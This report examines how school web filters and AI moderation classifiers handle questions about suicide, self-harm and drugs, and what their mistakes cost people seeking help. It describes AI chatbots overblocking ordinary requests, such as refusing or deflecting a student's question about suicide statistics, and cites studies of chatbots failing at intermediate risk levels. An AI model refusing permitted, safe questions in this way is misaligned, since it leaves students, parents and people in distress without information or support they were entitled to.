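# Filtering sensitive subjects by topic or by intent, and what it costs people seeking help

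## What a filter has to decide about a sensitive question

A content filter is software that checks a message, post or web page and decides whether a chatbot answers the message, the post stays up or the page loads. Schools run filters on their networks, online platforms use them for moderation, and the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build them around their models and partly into them. Suicide, self-harm, mental illness and drugs are difficult subjects for all of these filters because a person in danger, a person who means harm and a person writing an essay can use nearly the same words.

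A topic-level filter acts whenever a subject comes up, whatever the purpose of the message. An intent-level filter acts on what the writer appears to want to do. A context-aware filter also uses earlier messages, the user's age, or the setting, such as a school or clinic. Commercial products mix these approaches, so the labels describe single checks better than whole systems.

### Who brings these questions to a chatbot

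One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to a February survey of 5,119 people reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that young adults are much more likely to do this than older adults. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, surveyed 1,009 teenagers and young adults in November 2025, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026). Of those aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had turned to a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reported that most did so without telling anyone.

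British figures are higher. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in late 2025, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. "Wellbeing" is a broad term, which probably explains some of the difference from Pew's one in ten.

For judging filters, who these users are matters more than exactly how many there are. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 and found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly. Their sample came from a commercial panel, and they warn against treating it as nationally representative. Within it, people who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. In *One-third of users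 employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reports a similar pattern in another study, where nearly a third of adults who use generative AI go to it for mental health support, and almost half of those in severe distress do. So the people most vulnerable to a filter's mistakes seem to be over-represented among those who encounter it.

Mental Health UK's respondents most often gave ease of access as their reason for using a chatbot (41%), followed by long waits for care (24%) and discomfort about talking to friends or family (24%). In Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health had done so instead of using formal support. Of that group, 31% preferred the chatbot, 18% could not get formal support and 11% said the support on offer did not meet their needs. If a chatbot refuses to help someone in the 18%,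 they have no therapist to turn to instead.

The British poll also offers some evidence of both the help and the harm that a filter is supposed to manage. Among people who had used chatbots for mental health support, 21% said they got useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, including pointers to helplines, and 11% said they received harmful information about suicide.

### Six messages, three filters

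Six short messages show where the designs differ. The table assumes that each filter works as intended and that suicide, self-harm and drugs are on the topic-level filter's list.

| Message | Topic-level filter | Intent-level filter | Context-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks for suicide statistics | Stops it | Lets it pass | Lets it pass, unless earlier messages show distress |
| A person mentions past self-harm that they now manage | Stops it | Lets it pass | Lets it pass, unless the person has also described a recent relapse |
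| A person has thoughts of suicide but no plan | Stops it | Could go either way | Lets it pass to a supportive reply, with more caution if the risk has been rising |
| A parent asks about warning signs in a child | Stops it | Lets it pass | Lets it pass, with more care if the account seems to belong to a teenager |
| A person asks for a method | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A drug user asks which combinations are dangerous | Stops it | Lets it pass, unless the rules count drug use itself as misuse | Lets it pass, unless the person has spoken of wanting to die |

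The topic-level filter blocks all six, though only the request for a method clearly should be blocked. The filter is predictable and doesn't require guessing anyone's state of mind, but it denies the other five writers answers they could safely have had.

Many working systems behave much like this. A guardrail classifier is a small model that checks what goes into or comes out of a larger one. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, argue that general-purpose guardrails look for sensitive topics and do poorly at telling clinical risk apart from ordinary therapeutic talk. Such a guardrail may treat a mention of past self-harm, or of somebody else's, the same as a statement of present intent. It would make that mistake with both the person who manages an old habit and the worried parent, and it might make it with the student too. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide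 Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cite a 2025 study of now-old models in which Google's Gemini did not directly answer a question about the yearly number of suicides in the United States.

An intent-level filter would miss the third message because the writer has stated no intention to act, yet this person needs a good response more than the student does. Clinicians treat suicide risk as a spectrum. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range from passive thoughts (wishing to be dead) through active thoughts, planning and intent to preparation and an attempt, and they stress that people move both ways along it, sometimes within one conversation. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots matched clinical benchmarks adequately at the extremes of risk but failed systematically at intermediate levels. One of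 the studies it covers, by McBain and colleagues, put 30 questions to three chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. These were also older models.

A message that looks harmless alone can mean something else in context. Most people who ask the drug question are asking about safety, but someone who wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die may be asking for a method. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the model to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress. The parent's question is hard to judge for a different reason, because a filter has only the writer's word that they are a parent. A frightened fourteen-year-old might well ask about "my child".

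Current models differ in how well they use context. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, gave six models the same five signs of distress, either in one message or spread through a conversation about everyday tasks. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5, met the standard set by mental health support workers in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3–6% when they were scattered. The other two, both Claude models, met it in 68–97% of conversations when the signs came together and in 59–87% when they were scattered. The test shows that a context-aware filter is possible to a degree, but that a model may not use earlier messages even when it has them.

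### Two meanings of "intent"

"Intent" has two quite different meanings in this field, and documents often don't distinguish them. One is misuse intent, the wish to use an answer to cause harm, for instance by drugging another person. Misuse intent is a reason to withhold the answer, and refusing is most of what the system can do for the potential victim in that reply.

Self-harm intent is a person's intention to injure or kill themselves. It is also a reason to withhold some information, especially about methods. But here the writer is the person at risk, so it is equally a reason to offer help immediately. A bare refusal withholds the information without offering that help. Saltz and Leibowicz go further, writing that if a chatbot could intervene but cuts off the conversation instead, abandoning a user in crisis may itself be harmful.

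None of the six messages shows obvious intent to misuse the answer. The request for a method and the drug question could conceivably come from someone planning to hurt another person, but it is more natural to worry about the writer. A filter designed only with misusers in mind would therefore do little to help the people in the table.

Companies treat threats to others differently from self-harm, at least in the most serious cases. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it referred users who plan to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may report an imminent threat to the police. For self-harm, the company directed people to helplines and made no police referrals at the time, citing privacy. Farinhas and colleagues label the two separately for a similar reason. A therapist who hears a credible threat against a named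 person may have a legal duty to protect that person, while suicidal thoughts call for a risk assessment and a safety plan made with the patient.

Self-harm intent is hard to establish even face to face. Peart and colleagues cite research on 1,538 people who died by suicide within twelve months of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A high-risk rating is also a poor predictor of death. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center and put the number of people at high risk who die by suicide over the next couple of years at three or four in a hundred. It seems unreasonable to expect a filter to predict deaths from a few lines of text. It can more plausibly pick out people who need a different kind of reply now.

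### The flag, the action and the place of the check

A flag is a classifier's mark on a message, and how the system responds to it is a separate choice. Much confusion about "blocking" comes from conflating the two. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier on its Claude.ai chatbot that flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The flag brings up a banner that points to human support. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* lists what a user may find there: helplines and a digital safety plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up.

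A novelist who triggers that banner by mistake loses very little. If the same flag closed the conversation, the novelist would lose the answer, and someone in distress would lose a good deal more. So a designer can accept many false positives from a classifier when the action is mild, but needs far fewer when the action is a block.

Filters also differ in whether they check the user's message or the model's draft answer. Farinhas and colleagues' classifier assesses each user message in light of the conversation so far, before the model replies. OpenAI described classifiers that check the output and automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. Checking the output has an advantage with questions like the student's, because a table of national statistics is harmless however the question sounded.

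The model itself can also do the filtering. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. Anthropic also uses training, along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation on Claude.ai starts. This approach needs no separate flag, because the judgement is part of how the model writes its answer. However, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where the effects of training can weaken and a model that had correctly offered a hotline at the start might eventually give an answer it should have withheld.

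Account-level checks cover more than a single chat. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which the company keeps for a limited time to give later conversations context. Anthropic's classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Under its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns raised by user reports or third-party referrals, without a classifier.

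A user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether an input classifier, an output classifier or the model's training produced it. Published test results are also limited, because they often cover only one of these layers. Anthropic, for example, ran its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's own tendencies more clearly.

### Counting the mistakes

Overblocking means blocking, refusing or deflecting a message that should have been answered. Deflecting counts because a student who asks for statistics and receives only a hotline number still doesn't have the statistics. A missed case is the opposite error, in which a message shows misuse or danger and the filter lets it pass without a suitable response. A chatbot that treats a person with suicidal thoughts but no plan as someone making small talk has missed a case, even if it gave out no dangerous information.

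Four quantities describe how often a filter errs.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the filter flags. If 100 messages come from people in danger and the filter flags 90, its sensitivity is 90%. Engineers usually call this recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless messages that the filter leaves alone.
- **Base rate** is the share of all messages, or of all users, that are true cases.
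- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged messages that are true cases. Engineers call it precision.

How often a filter's flags are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is low for suicide risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

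Test sets can hide this. Farinhas and colleagues had psychologists play patients in low-risk and high-risk conversations with a chatbot, and 1.8% of the messages were labeled as self-harm. That is about 36 times OpenAI's estimate for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the same classifier would have a far higher positive predictive value on this test set than on ChatGPT.

To calculate any of these measures, someone must also decide which messages are true cases. Anthropic sorted its single-message tests into clear risk, benign and ambiguous requests. Its late-2025 models responded appropriately to about 99% of the clear-risk requests and refused fewer than one in a thousand of the benign ones. The post doesn't report scores for the ambiguous group, where the student, the novelist and the person hinting at distress are hardest to tell apart. Experts also disagree about ambiguous messages. The three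 psychologists who labelled each message for Farinhas and colleagues were unanimous 94.4% of the time, but 96.3% of the messages were safe by majority vote, and high agreement is easy to reach when one label fits nearly everything. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.57.

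## Blocking by keyword and site category in schools

Web filters in US schools are close to the simplest kind of topic-level filter. The software has the address of the page a student wants, sometimes the words of a search, and the student's grade or account type. It usually cannot determine why the student wants the page. Schools have used such filters for more than twenty years, so there is a long record of their errors, although much of it concerns sexual health and LGBTQ+ pages and less of it concerns suicide or drugs.

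### From web address to block page

Filter companies sort websites into categories such as games, social media, health and pornography. The district that buys the filter chooses which categories to block, according to *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by the US technology newsroom The Markup. When a student requests a page, the software looks up the site's category and shows a block page if the district has blocked that category for the student's group. Younger pupils, high school students, staff and guests can all have different settings. Districts can also make exceptions for single sites, and The Markup found that they routinely have to, because the blocked categories include sites they want students to reach.

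Districts often choose which categories to block without knowing everything they cover, because filtering companies treat their lists as proprietary. Some labels are misleading. Securly, whose filter is in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites and is not meant to include pornography. An administrator could easily select it thinking it blocks pornography. Catch-all categories for sites without a proper label were among the three most-blocked categories in four districts, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*. A small counselling service with a new website might well be placed in one of these.

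Keyword rules match words instead of addresses. A school can use them to allow a search engine but stop particular searches, or to block any page that contains a listed word. In Clark County, Nevada, the district's filter blocked a student newspaper's story because it mentioned a particular social network once. Southwest Shadow's *The Problems with Clark County's Internet Monitoring* (2023), the newspaper's editorial about the block, identified the company only by its blue bird logo, in case the filter blocked the editorial too.

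Keyword blocking matters more when the word is "suicide", because a rule that ignores the surrounding words is likely to block searches for help. In 2023 WIRED analysed more than 117 million filter records from public schools in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that the filter had blocked a student's search for a suicide prevention hotline.

A record like this shows that the filter refused a search, but not whether the student then found the number on a phone, asked a teacher or gave up. The other investigations and surveys of school filters have the same limit, because they rely on counts of blocked requests or people's reports of them, and none tracked students' health afterward.

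Some schools also use their software to alert staff. Ross Young of the filter company Linewize says in its *How Schools Can use Web Filtering to Assist with Students' Mental Health* that filtering has grown from blocking pornography to using AI to look for early signs of self-harm. When a student searches for a hotline, an alert is in principle much better than a block, because a counsellor could get the alert while the student gets the number. But alerts can be wrong too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, studied the flags produced by GoGuardian, the product used in Clark County. In *GoGuardian*, it called them overbroad and inaccurate and wrote that administrators have to separate genuine threats from false leads themselves.

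### What federal law requires

Almost every US school has a filter because of the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000. The Act applies to schools and libraries that get discounted internet access through E-Rate, a federal programme that pays out roughly $2.5 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund's E-Rate Program* (2026).

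The Act requires only a narrow filter. USAC's *CIPA*, guidance from the body that administers E-Rate, limits the duty to "visual depictions" that are obscene, are child pornography or, on computers that people under 17 use, are "harmful to minors". That last phrase covers only sexual images that, taken as a whole, have no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. A written page about suicide, self-harm or drugs is outside the definition, even if it is dangerous.

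Districts may block more than the law requires. Their internet safety policies must address minors' access to "inappropriate matter", and the school board or another local authority decides what counts. Schools must also monitor what minors do online, although the Act doesn't require them to track internet use, according to the FCC's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*. CIPA therefore doesn't require a district to block a suicide prevention site, but it doesn't clearly forbid it either.

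The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can withhold the subsidy from a district that fails to filter pornography, but The Markup notes that the Act sets no consequence for filtering too much. Administrators who are unsure about a site therefore have good reason to block it.

The courts have imposed some limits. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the Act for public libraries, on the understanding that users aged 17 and over could ask the library to unblock a site. A court in Missouri later ruled against the Camdenton school district, whose filter blocked supportive LGBTQ+ sites while leaving hostile ones open. Because that case was about favouring one viewpoint, it would probably do little to help a student whose district blocks every page about suicide.

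### What a stricter setting gains and loses

The clearest measurements of overblocking are old. In 2002 Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues published a test of filters in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, then checked which of the resulting sites seven filtering products would block, each at two or three levels of strictness. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reported that the strictness level mattered more than the choice of product.

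| Setting | Health sites blocked (mean) | Pornography sites blocked (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% | 87% |
| Middle | 5% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 91% |

Sensitivity to pornography therefore rose by four percentage points across the whole range, while specificity on health sites fell from 98.6% to 76%.

Most of that loss comes from moving to the strictest setting. Suppose students at a school request 1,000 pornographic sites and 1,000 health sites. Going from the loosest setting to the middle one blocks another 30 pornographic sites and 36 health sites, which some schools might accept. Going from the middle setting to the strictest blocks about 10 more pornographic sites and 190 more health sites, or 19 health sites for every extra pornographic one. The published percentages are rounded, so the true ratio could be quite different, but it is at least about nine to one. If students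 look up health topics more often than pornography at school, the strictest setting blocks even more health sites for every extra pornographic one.

In *See No Evil* (2002), the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, concluded that filters can block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, provided that schools avoid the strictest settings. That seems right for the average health site, but it is less reassuring for anyone whose question is close to the filtered subject. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about one in ten non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", around seven times the average for health sites. At the middle setting, they blocked between 20% and 27%, depending on the term.

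Filters and the web have changed a great deal since 2002, so these percentages may not hold for current products. The study is more useful as a warning about relying on averages. It also tested software meant mainly to block pornography, so a blocked health page was usually an error. If a district blocks a category for drugs or self-harm, however, that category may be designed to include health pages on the subject, in which case more accurate sorting by the vendor won't unblock them.

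Richardson worried that people without internet access at home would lose most from blocking. She told the Associated Press that they are also at the highest risk for some of the medical problems they might look up.

### What district records show

The Markup asked 26 districts for records of what their filters had blocked, in most cases over the previous 30 days. Sixteen districts in 11 states supplied some records, and nearly all the others refused, citing cybersecurity. The records contained more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month.

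That total is a poor measure of how often people were kept from help, because it includes advertisements and images within pages that otherwise loaded, as well as requests from guests on the school network. The sample is also not random, since the reporters began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books in the 2022–23 school year. The records are good evidence of what some districts block, but they don't reliably indicate how common such blocking is nationally.

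The records show that districts block far more than the sexual images that CIPA covers. Thirteen districts disclosed the categories behind their blocks. Games and social media came up most often, and pornography or nudity was not among the ten most-blocked categories in any district. Nine of the 13 blocked sites in a "health" category, and eight blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion". Some of these blocks may have affected only guests, whose settings are often stricter. Officials in two districts said this was why the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, appeared in the records.

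The best-documented block that definitely applied to students and involved suicide was in Rockwood, a school district near St Louis, Missouri. Its filter kept middle school students from the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention resources for LGBTQ+ young people. One student remembered a teacher putting up a Trevor Project poster so that students would know help was available, but the student couldn't have opened the site on the school network.

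A filter category for LGBTQ+ resources triggered the block, not the subject of suicide. Rockwood's filter, ContentKeeper, calls this category "human sexuality," and the district blocked it. The records list almost 50 sites under this label, none of which hosted pornographic images. A district could therefore decide to allow all suicide prevention content and still block a suicide prevention service because of who it serves.

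Rockwood later unblocked the Trevor Project's site for high school students after individual requests, but kept it blocked for younger ones. In Katy, Texas, a student, Cameron Samuels, persuaded the school board to unblock the whole category for high schools. The board then rejected a parent's request to unblock the Trevor Project in elementary schools. Access in both districts depended on grade level, which is a crude guide to who needs a crisis service. Some chatbot companies now set similar limits by age.

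Only three of the 16 districts let students ask directly for a site to be unblocked. Three more take requests through teachers, and the other ten give students no way to ask. Even where requests are allowed, a student with suicidal thoughts would have to tell an adult which site they wanted. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot seems unlikely to do that.

District officials defended their caution. Bob Deneau, Rockwood's chief information officer, said his department works with teachers and asks whether unblocking a category has an educational purpose. A crisis service is hard to justify on that basis because students rarely need one for a lesson. In Manatee County, Florida, technology chief Scott Hansen said the most widely used filters now categorise the web well and few teachers ask for changes. He may be right about the categories, but The Markup's interviews suggest that few people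 complain partly because many have given up, and some students don't know they can ask.

Impero, which sells ContentKeeper, didn't respond to The Markup. Joshua Mukai, Securly's vice president of marketing, argued that the "sexual content" category helps schools avoid overblocking, because they can use it to allow such sites for suitable age groups. His argument has some merit, since Seattle's schools use Securly and the March records showed that the district left the category open. But this works only if administrators understand what the label covers. Two other companies, iboss and Lightspeed, removed their LGBTQ+ categories after a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union, so their customers can't block those sites by ticking one box.

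### What students run into, and how they get round it

The most useful source of national figures is *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights in technology. It draws on online surveys of 1,316 high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents from the summer of 2024. Of the teachers, 97% said their school used a filter. At schools with filters, about 70% of students and a similar share of teachers said the software had blocked something students needed for an assignment. Of the students, 46% said it had interfered with an assignment at least three times in the past school year.

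The survey is less precise on sensitive subjects. Twenty-eight percent of teachers said their school blocks LGBTQ+ content, and about half of teachers at schools with filters thought material on reproductive health or sexual orientation was more likely than other content to be blocked. These answers are impressions, and teachers may not know the filter settings. The published results on filtering don't cover suicide, self-harm or drugs separately, so they include no estimate of how often a student looking for help gets a block page.

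Richardson's worry about people without other access still seems relevant. In an earlier CDT survey cited by The Markup, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters can make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty.

In the 2024 survey, 62% of students said they had used workarounds to get past the filter, and 75% of teachers said their students had. Elizabeth Laird, the lead author, told CalMatters that this raises the question of whether filters do more harm than good. The survey results aren't enough to answer that question, because a filter that students sometimes evade may still prevent many accidental or impulsive visits. Workarounds also make the harm from overblocking harder to estimate, since a student whose request was blocked may have found the information anyway. But students may not make as much effort to reach a helpline as they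 would to reach a game.

More recent reporting shows that filters still miss material they were bought to block. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, interviewed more than 45 parents, educators and experts for a 2026 article about school devices. In one district with a filter, a second grader searched for a sexually explicit term and got a Wikipedia page with pictures. Brian Larkin of GoGuardian said that students use proxy servers, which pass web traffic through another computer, and hide games inside sites that look suitable for school. GoGuardian has begun using AI to block these workarounds. The article gives no figures for how many legitimate pages the new system blocks by mistake.

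Students who hit a block often turn to a phone. Several told The Markup that they used their phones to look up blocked pages, and one said she emailed documents to herself to open on her school laptop. In June 2026 the FCC opened a review that could affect this use of phones. According to the FCC's *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), CIPA currently requires schools to filter only their own computers. Some schools already filter personal devices on their networks as well. The commission asked whether it should require filtering on any device that uses an E-Rate-funded connection, and whether schools should have to block social media to keep their funding. The deadline for replies to other people's comments passed on November 12.

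Such a rule presumably wouldn't cover a phone on its own mobile data, but a student who can't afford a data plan and relies on school Wi-Fi would lose the workaround. The Congressional Research Service's list of the main questions in the review includes screen time, personal devices and whether districts have too much discretion over how they filter, but not overblocking.

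## How AI moderation labels sort self-harm, drugs and distress

A moderation classifier analyzes the message itself, whereas a school's web filter often has little more than a page's address, so the classifier has some chance of telling a question about suicide from an encouragement to attempt it. Its accuracy depends on how its makers defined the categories and trained it to apply them. What happens to the user then depends on the developer who builds the classifier into an application.

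### From a message to a flag

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service for text and images. According to OpenAI's guide, the service gives each of 13 categories a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in that category. A self-harm score of 0.9 therefore indicates fairly high confidence that the text fits the definition, but doesn't measure how much danger the writer is in. The service also gives a yes-or-no result for each category and an overall flag, which is yes if any category crosses its threshold.

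Developers can accept OpenAI's yes-or-no results or apply their own thresholds to the scores. For example, a threshold of 0.5 for every category would flag a message that scores 0.62 for one category and below 0.2 for all the others, but a threshold of 0.7 would not.

Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail classifiers, consists of language models that take a list of categories and a conversation as input. The output is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Developers who want a score can apply a threshold to the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as its first word, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains. Llama Guard uses separate prompts for users' messages and chatbots' replies. The prompt for checking a reply also includes the user's question, so the model can classify a short answer in context.

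Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, measures severity instead of confidence. Microsoft defines severity as how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. The service rates text from 0 to 7 and can merge these ratings into four levels. The developer chooses the level at which the filter acts. On another documentation page, Microsoft calls the low threshold the "least restrictive" setting, although it states on the same page that this setting flags the most content. The notes on restrictiveness seem to be reversed, and a developer who trusted them could block far more than intended.

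### What the self-harm and drug categories cover

OpenAI has three labels for self-harm, a term that in its definitions includes suicide and eating disorders:

- **self-harm** covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.
- **self-harm/intent** covers content in which the speaker says that they are harming themselves or intend to.
- **self-harm/instructions** covers content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions or advice on how to do it.

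OpenAI's moderation guide lists no label for drugs. The nearest is "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. The guide's example, "how to shoplift", reads more like a request than an instruction, so the label apparently covers requests too. The definition doesn't make clear whether the label covers advice on safer drug use.

Llama Guard's categories come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The consortium's benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), uses 12 hazard categories to judge chatbots' responses and doesn't classify users' messages. Llama Guard 4 keeps much of this focus on responses. Its self-harm category is for content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" intentional self-harm. Its category for non-violent crimes lists making and trafficking narcotics as examples, but not personal use. A separate category covers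 specialised financial, medical or legal advice.

Meta wrote these definitions as rules about what an AI model shouldn't create, so applying them to a user takes some interpretation. Someone who says they want to die hasn't enabled or encouraged anything, so on a literal reading the message is safe.

NVIDIA's Aegis is a taxonomy and dataset for training guardrails. Its policy, published in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), lists "confessions or intent of self harm" as a violation. The policy allows general information such as statistics, but when someone expresses or implies a wish to harm themselves, it bars any information or advice except about appropriate health resources. Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from suggesting that the person call a friend.

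Aegis's drug rules bar encouraging or assisting use as well as trafficking, and they cover alcohol and tobacco. A chatbot may still give general information about what substances contain and their effects.

In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA came close to banning the subject of self-harm, with a category that covered "any discussion of self harm" outside a contextualised passage, such as a paragraph from a book. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a more recent NVIDIA moderator that still has categories for self-harm and controlled substances, but also lets developers supply their own policy.

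Azure has no drug category. For self-harm, it puts statistics, education and medical content at the "safe" level. The "low" level covers fiction and personal experiences, such as seeking professional help. "Medium" covers wishes about suicide and requests for advice on how to self-harm, and "high" covers methods of suicide and content that glorifies it.

The problem with rating text by the consequences of showing it is clearest at the medium level, which includes both a person's wish to die and a bully's message telling someone else to die. A moderator might want to hide both on a public forum, but in a private chat the person who wishes to die needs a reply. In Microsoft's example of low-severity text, someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide asks for advice. A filter set to act at the low level would flag that message.

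### The six messages under the written definitions

The table sorts the same six messages as before by what the definitions say. Actual classifiers may give different results.

| Message | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 | Aegis | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks for suicide statistics | No label | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A person mentions past self-harm that they now manage | No label, unless the message depicts the act | Safe | Probably unsafe, as a confession | Low or medium |
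| A person has thoughts of suicide but no plan | Unclear, since thoughts may not amount to intent | Safe | Probably unsafe | Low or medium |
| A parent asks about warning signs in a child | No label | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A person asks for a method | Probably self-harm/instructions | Probably self-harm | Unsafe | Medium or high |
| A drug user asks which combinations are dangerous | Probably no label | Safe, though the answer might count as medical advice | Could go either way | No drug category |

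All four policies allow the student's and the parent's prompts. Even the request for a method takes some interpretation, because the person is asking for instructions, not giving them. Ghosh and colleagues dealt with this by marking a prompt as unsafe if it was the type that draws a harmful response. OpenAI's shoplifting example is consistent with this approach.

The policies differ most on the two people who disclose something about themselves. Llama Guard's definitions cover neither, which avoids a block but also gives the application no signal that either might need support. Aegis would probably flag both under the same category as someone promoting suicide. OpenAI's intent label comes closest to describing a person in danger, but it may not cover the one who has thoughts but no plan.

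### Where the overblocking comes from

Except for the Nemotron-4 definition and parts of Aegis, these policies are much narrower than a ban on the subject. So if an application blocks the student's question about statistics, the written definition is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the classifier misapplied its definition, or the developer blocked content the classifier had labeled for another purpose.

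Classifiers can misapply a definition partly because it may not be included in their input. Ghosh and colleagues trained some versions of their guardrail with full descriptions of what each category allows and forbids, and others with only the category names. In their final training mix, the two approaches performed about equally on average, with scores of 0.812 and 0.813 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model can already interpret a hazard from its name. That seems plausible for the average case, but the tests mixed many kinds of harm, so they don't establish that a model given only the words "Suicide and Self Harm" will correctly allow statistics.

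The training labels are uncertain as well. Twelve annotators worked on the Aegis data and agreed about 74% of the time. They could mark ambiguous text as "Needs Caution", which was the majority label for 13% of the human-labelled examples (3,840 of 29,048). Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe in their experiments. They note that a developer who wants a more defensive filter can count them as unsafe. That choice alone could make a filter trained on the same data noticeably stricter.

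A category meant for something else can also catch conversations about mental health. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers on 258 counselling transcripts. Llama Guard 3 marked 28% as unsafe, about nine in ten of them for specialised advice. This is expected from the category's definition, since counsellors give advice. A developer building a support service could remove or rewrite the category, because Llama Guard accepts customised descriptions. OpenAI's labels are fixed, and its moderation model didn't use other taxonomies when Kim and colleagues tried to supply them.

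The simplest way to overblock is to refuse whenever the overall flag is positive. OpenAI's guide advises treating scores as signals for the application's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and suggests using the flag for a first pass before looking at the categories and scores.

The guide also warns that a refusal or other careful reply can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A supportive message that mentions suicide and gives a helpline number might be flagged, so an application that discards every flagged reply could lose the best answer its model produced. This can be worse when the application displays text as the model writes it. The scores arrive only after the full reply is ready, so the message might disappear while the user is still reading it.

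Blocking all flagged text does the most damage with self-harm/intent, because that label marks the person who most needs an answer. OpenAI's separate labels let a developer respond to that person while withholding text labelled self-harm/instructions, but the overall flag combines the two. The guide's examples of how to use the results are filtering content, sending a request for review and intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. Acting against an account could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

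Few taxonomies have anything like the intent label. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 taxonomies and found 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify. Of these, 104 described a model's output, 25 a user's intent and 15 the user's situation or the effect on them. The only label they found in a working classifier that concerned the user's own safety was self-harm/intent.

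That may be slightly too strict, since Aegis and Azure also cover people who say they want to harm themselves. But both put these people's messages in the same category as harmful content, so an application can't use the label alone to treat them differently. Egal and Taskin's other main finding is harder to dispute. None of the categories they could classify was meant for users who reveal that someone else is hurting them, such as a child describing abuse at home.

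### What OpenAI's accuracy scores mean

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score for each label, including 0.841 for general self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm/intent, 0.673 for self-harm/instructions and 0.747 for illicit.

These scores are areas under a precision-recall curve. Precision is also called positive predictive value, and recall is also called sensitivity. A high threshold usually produces few flags, most of them correct. Lowering it catches more true cases but usually adds false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarises how well the classifier ranks true cases above the rest. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that ranks at random scores roughly the proportion of true cases in the test set.

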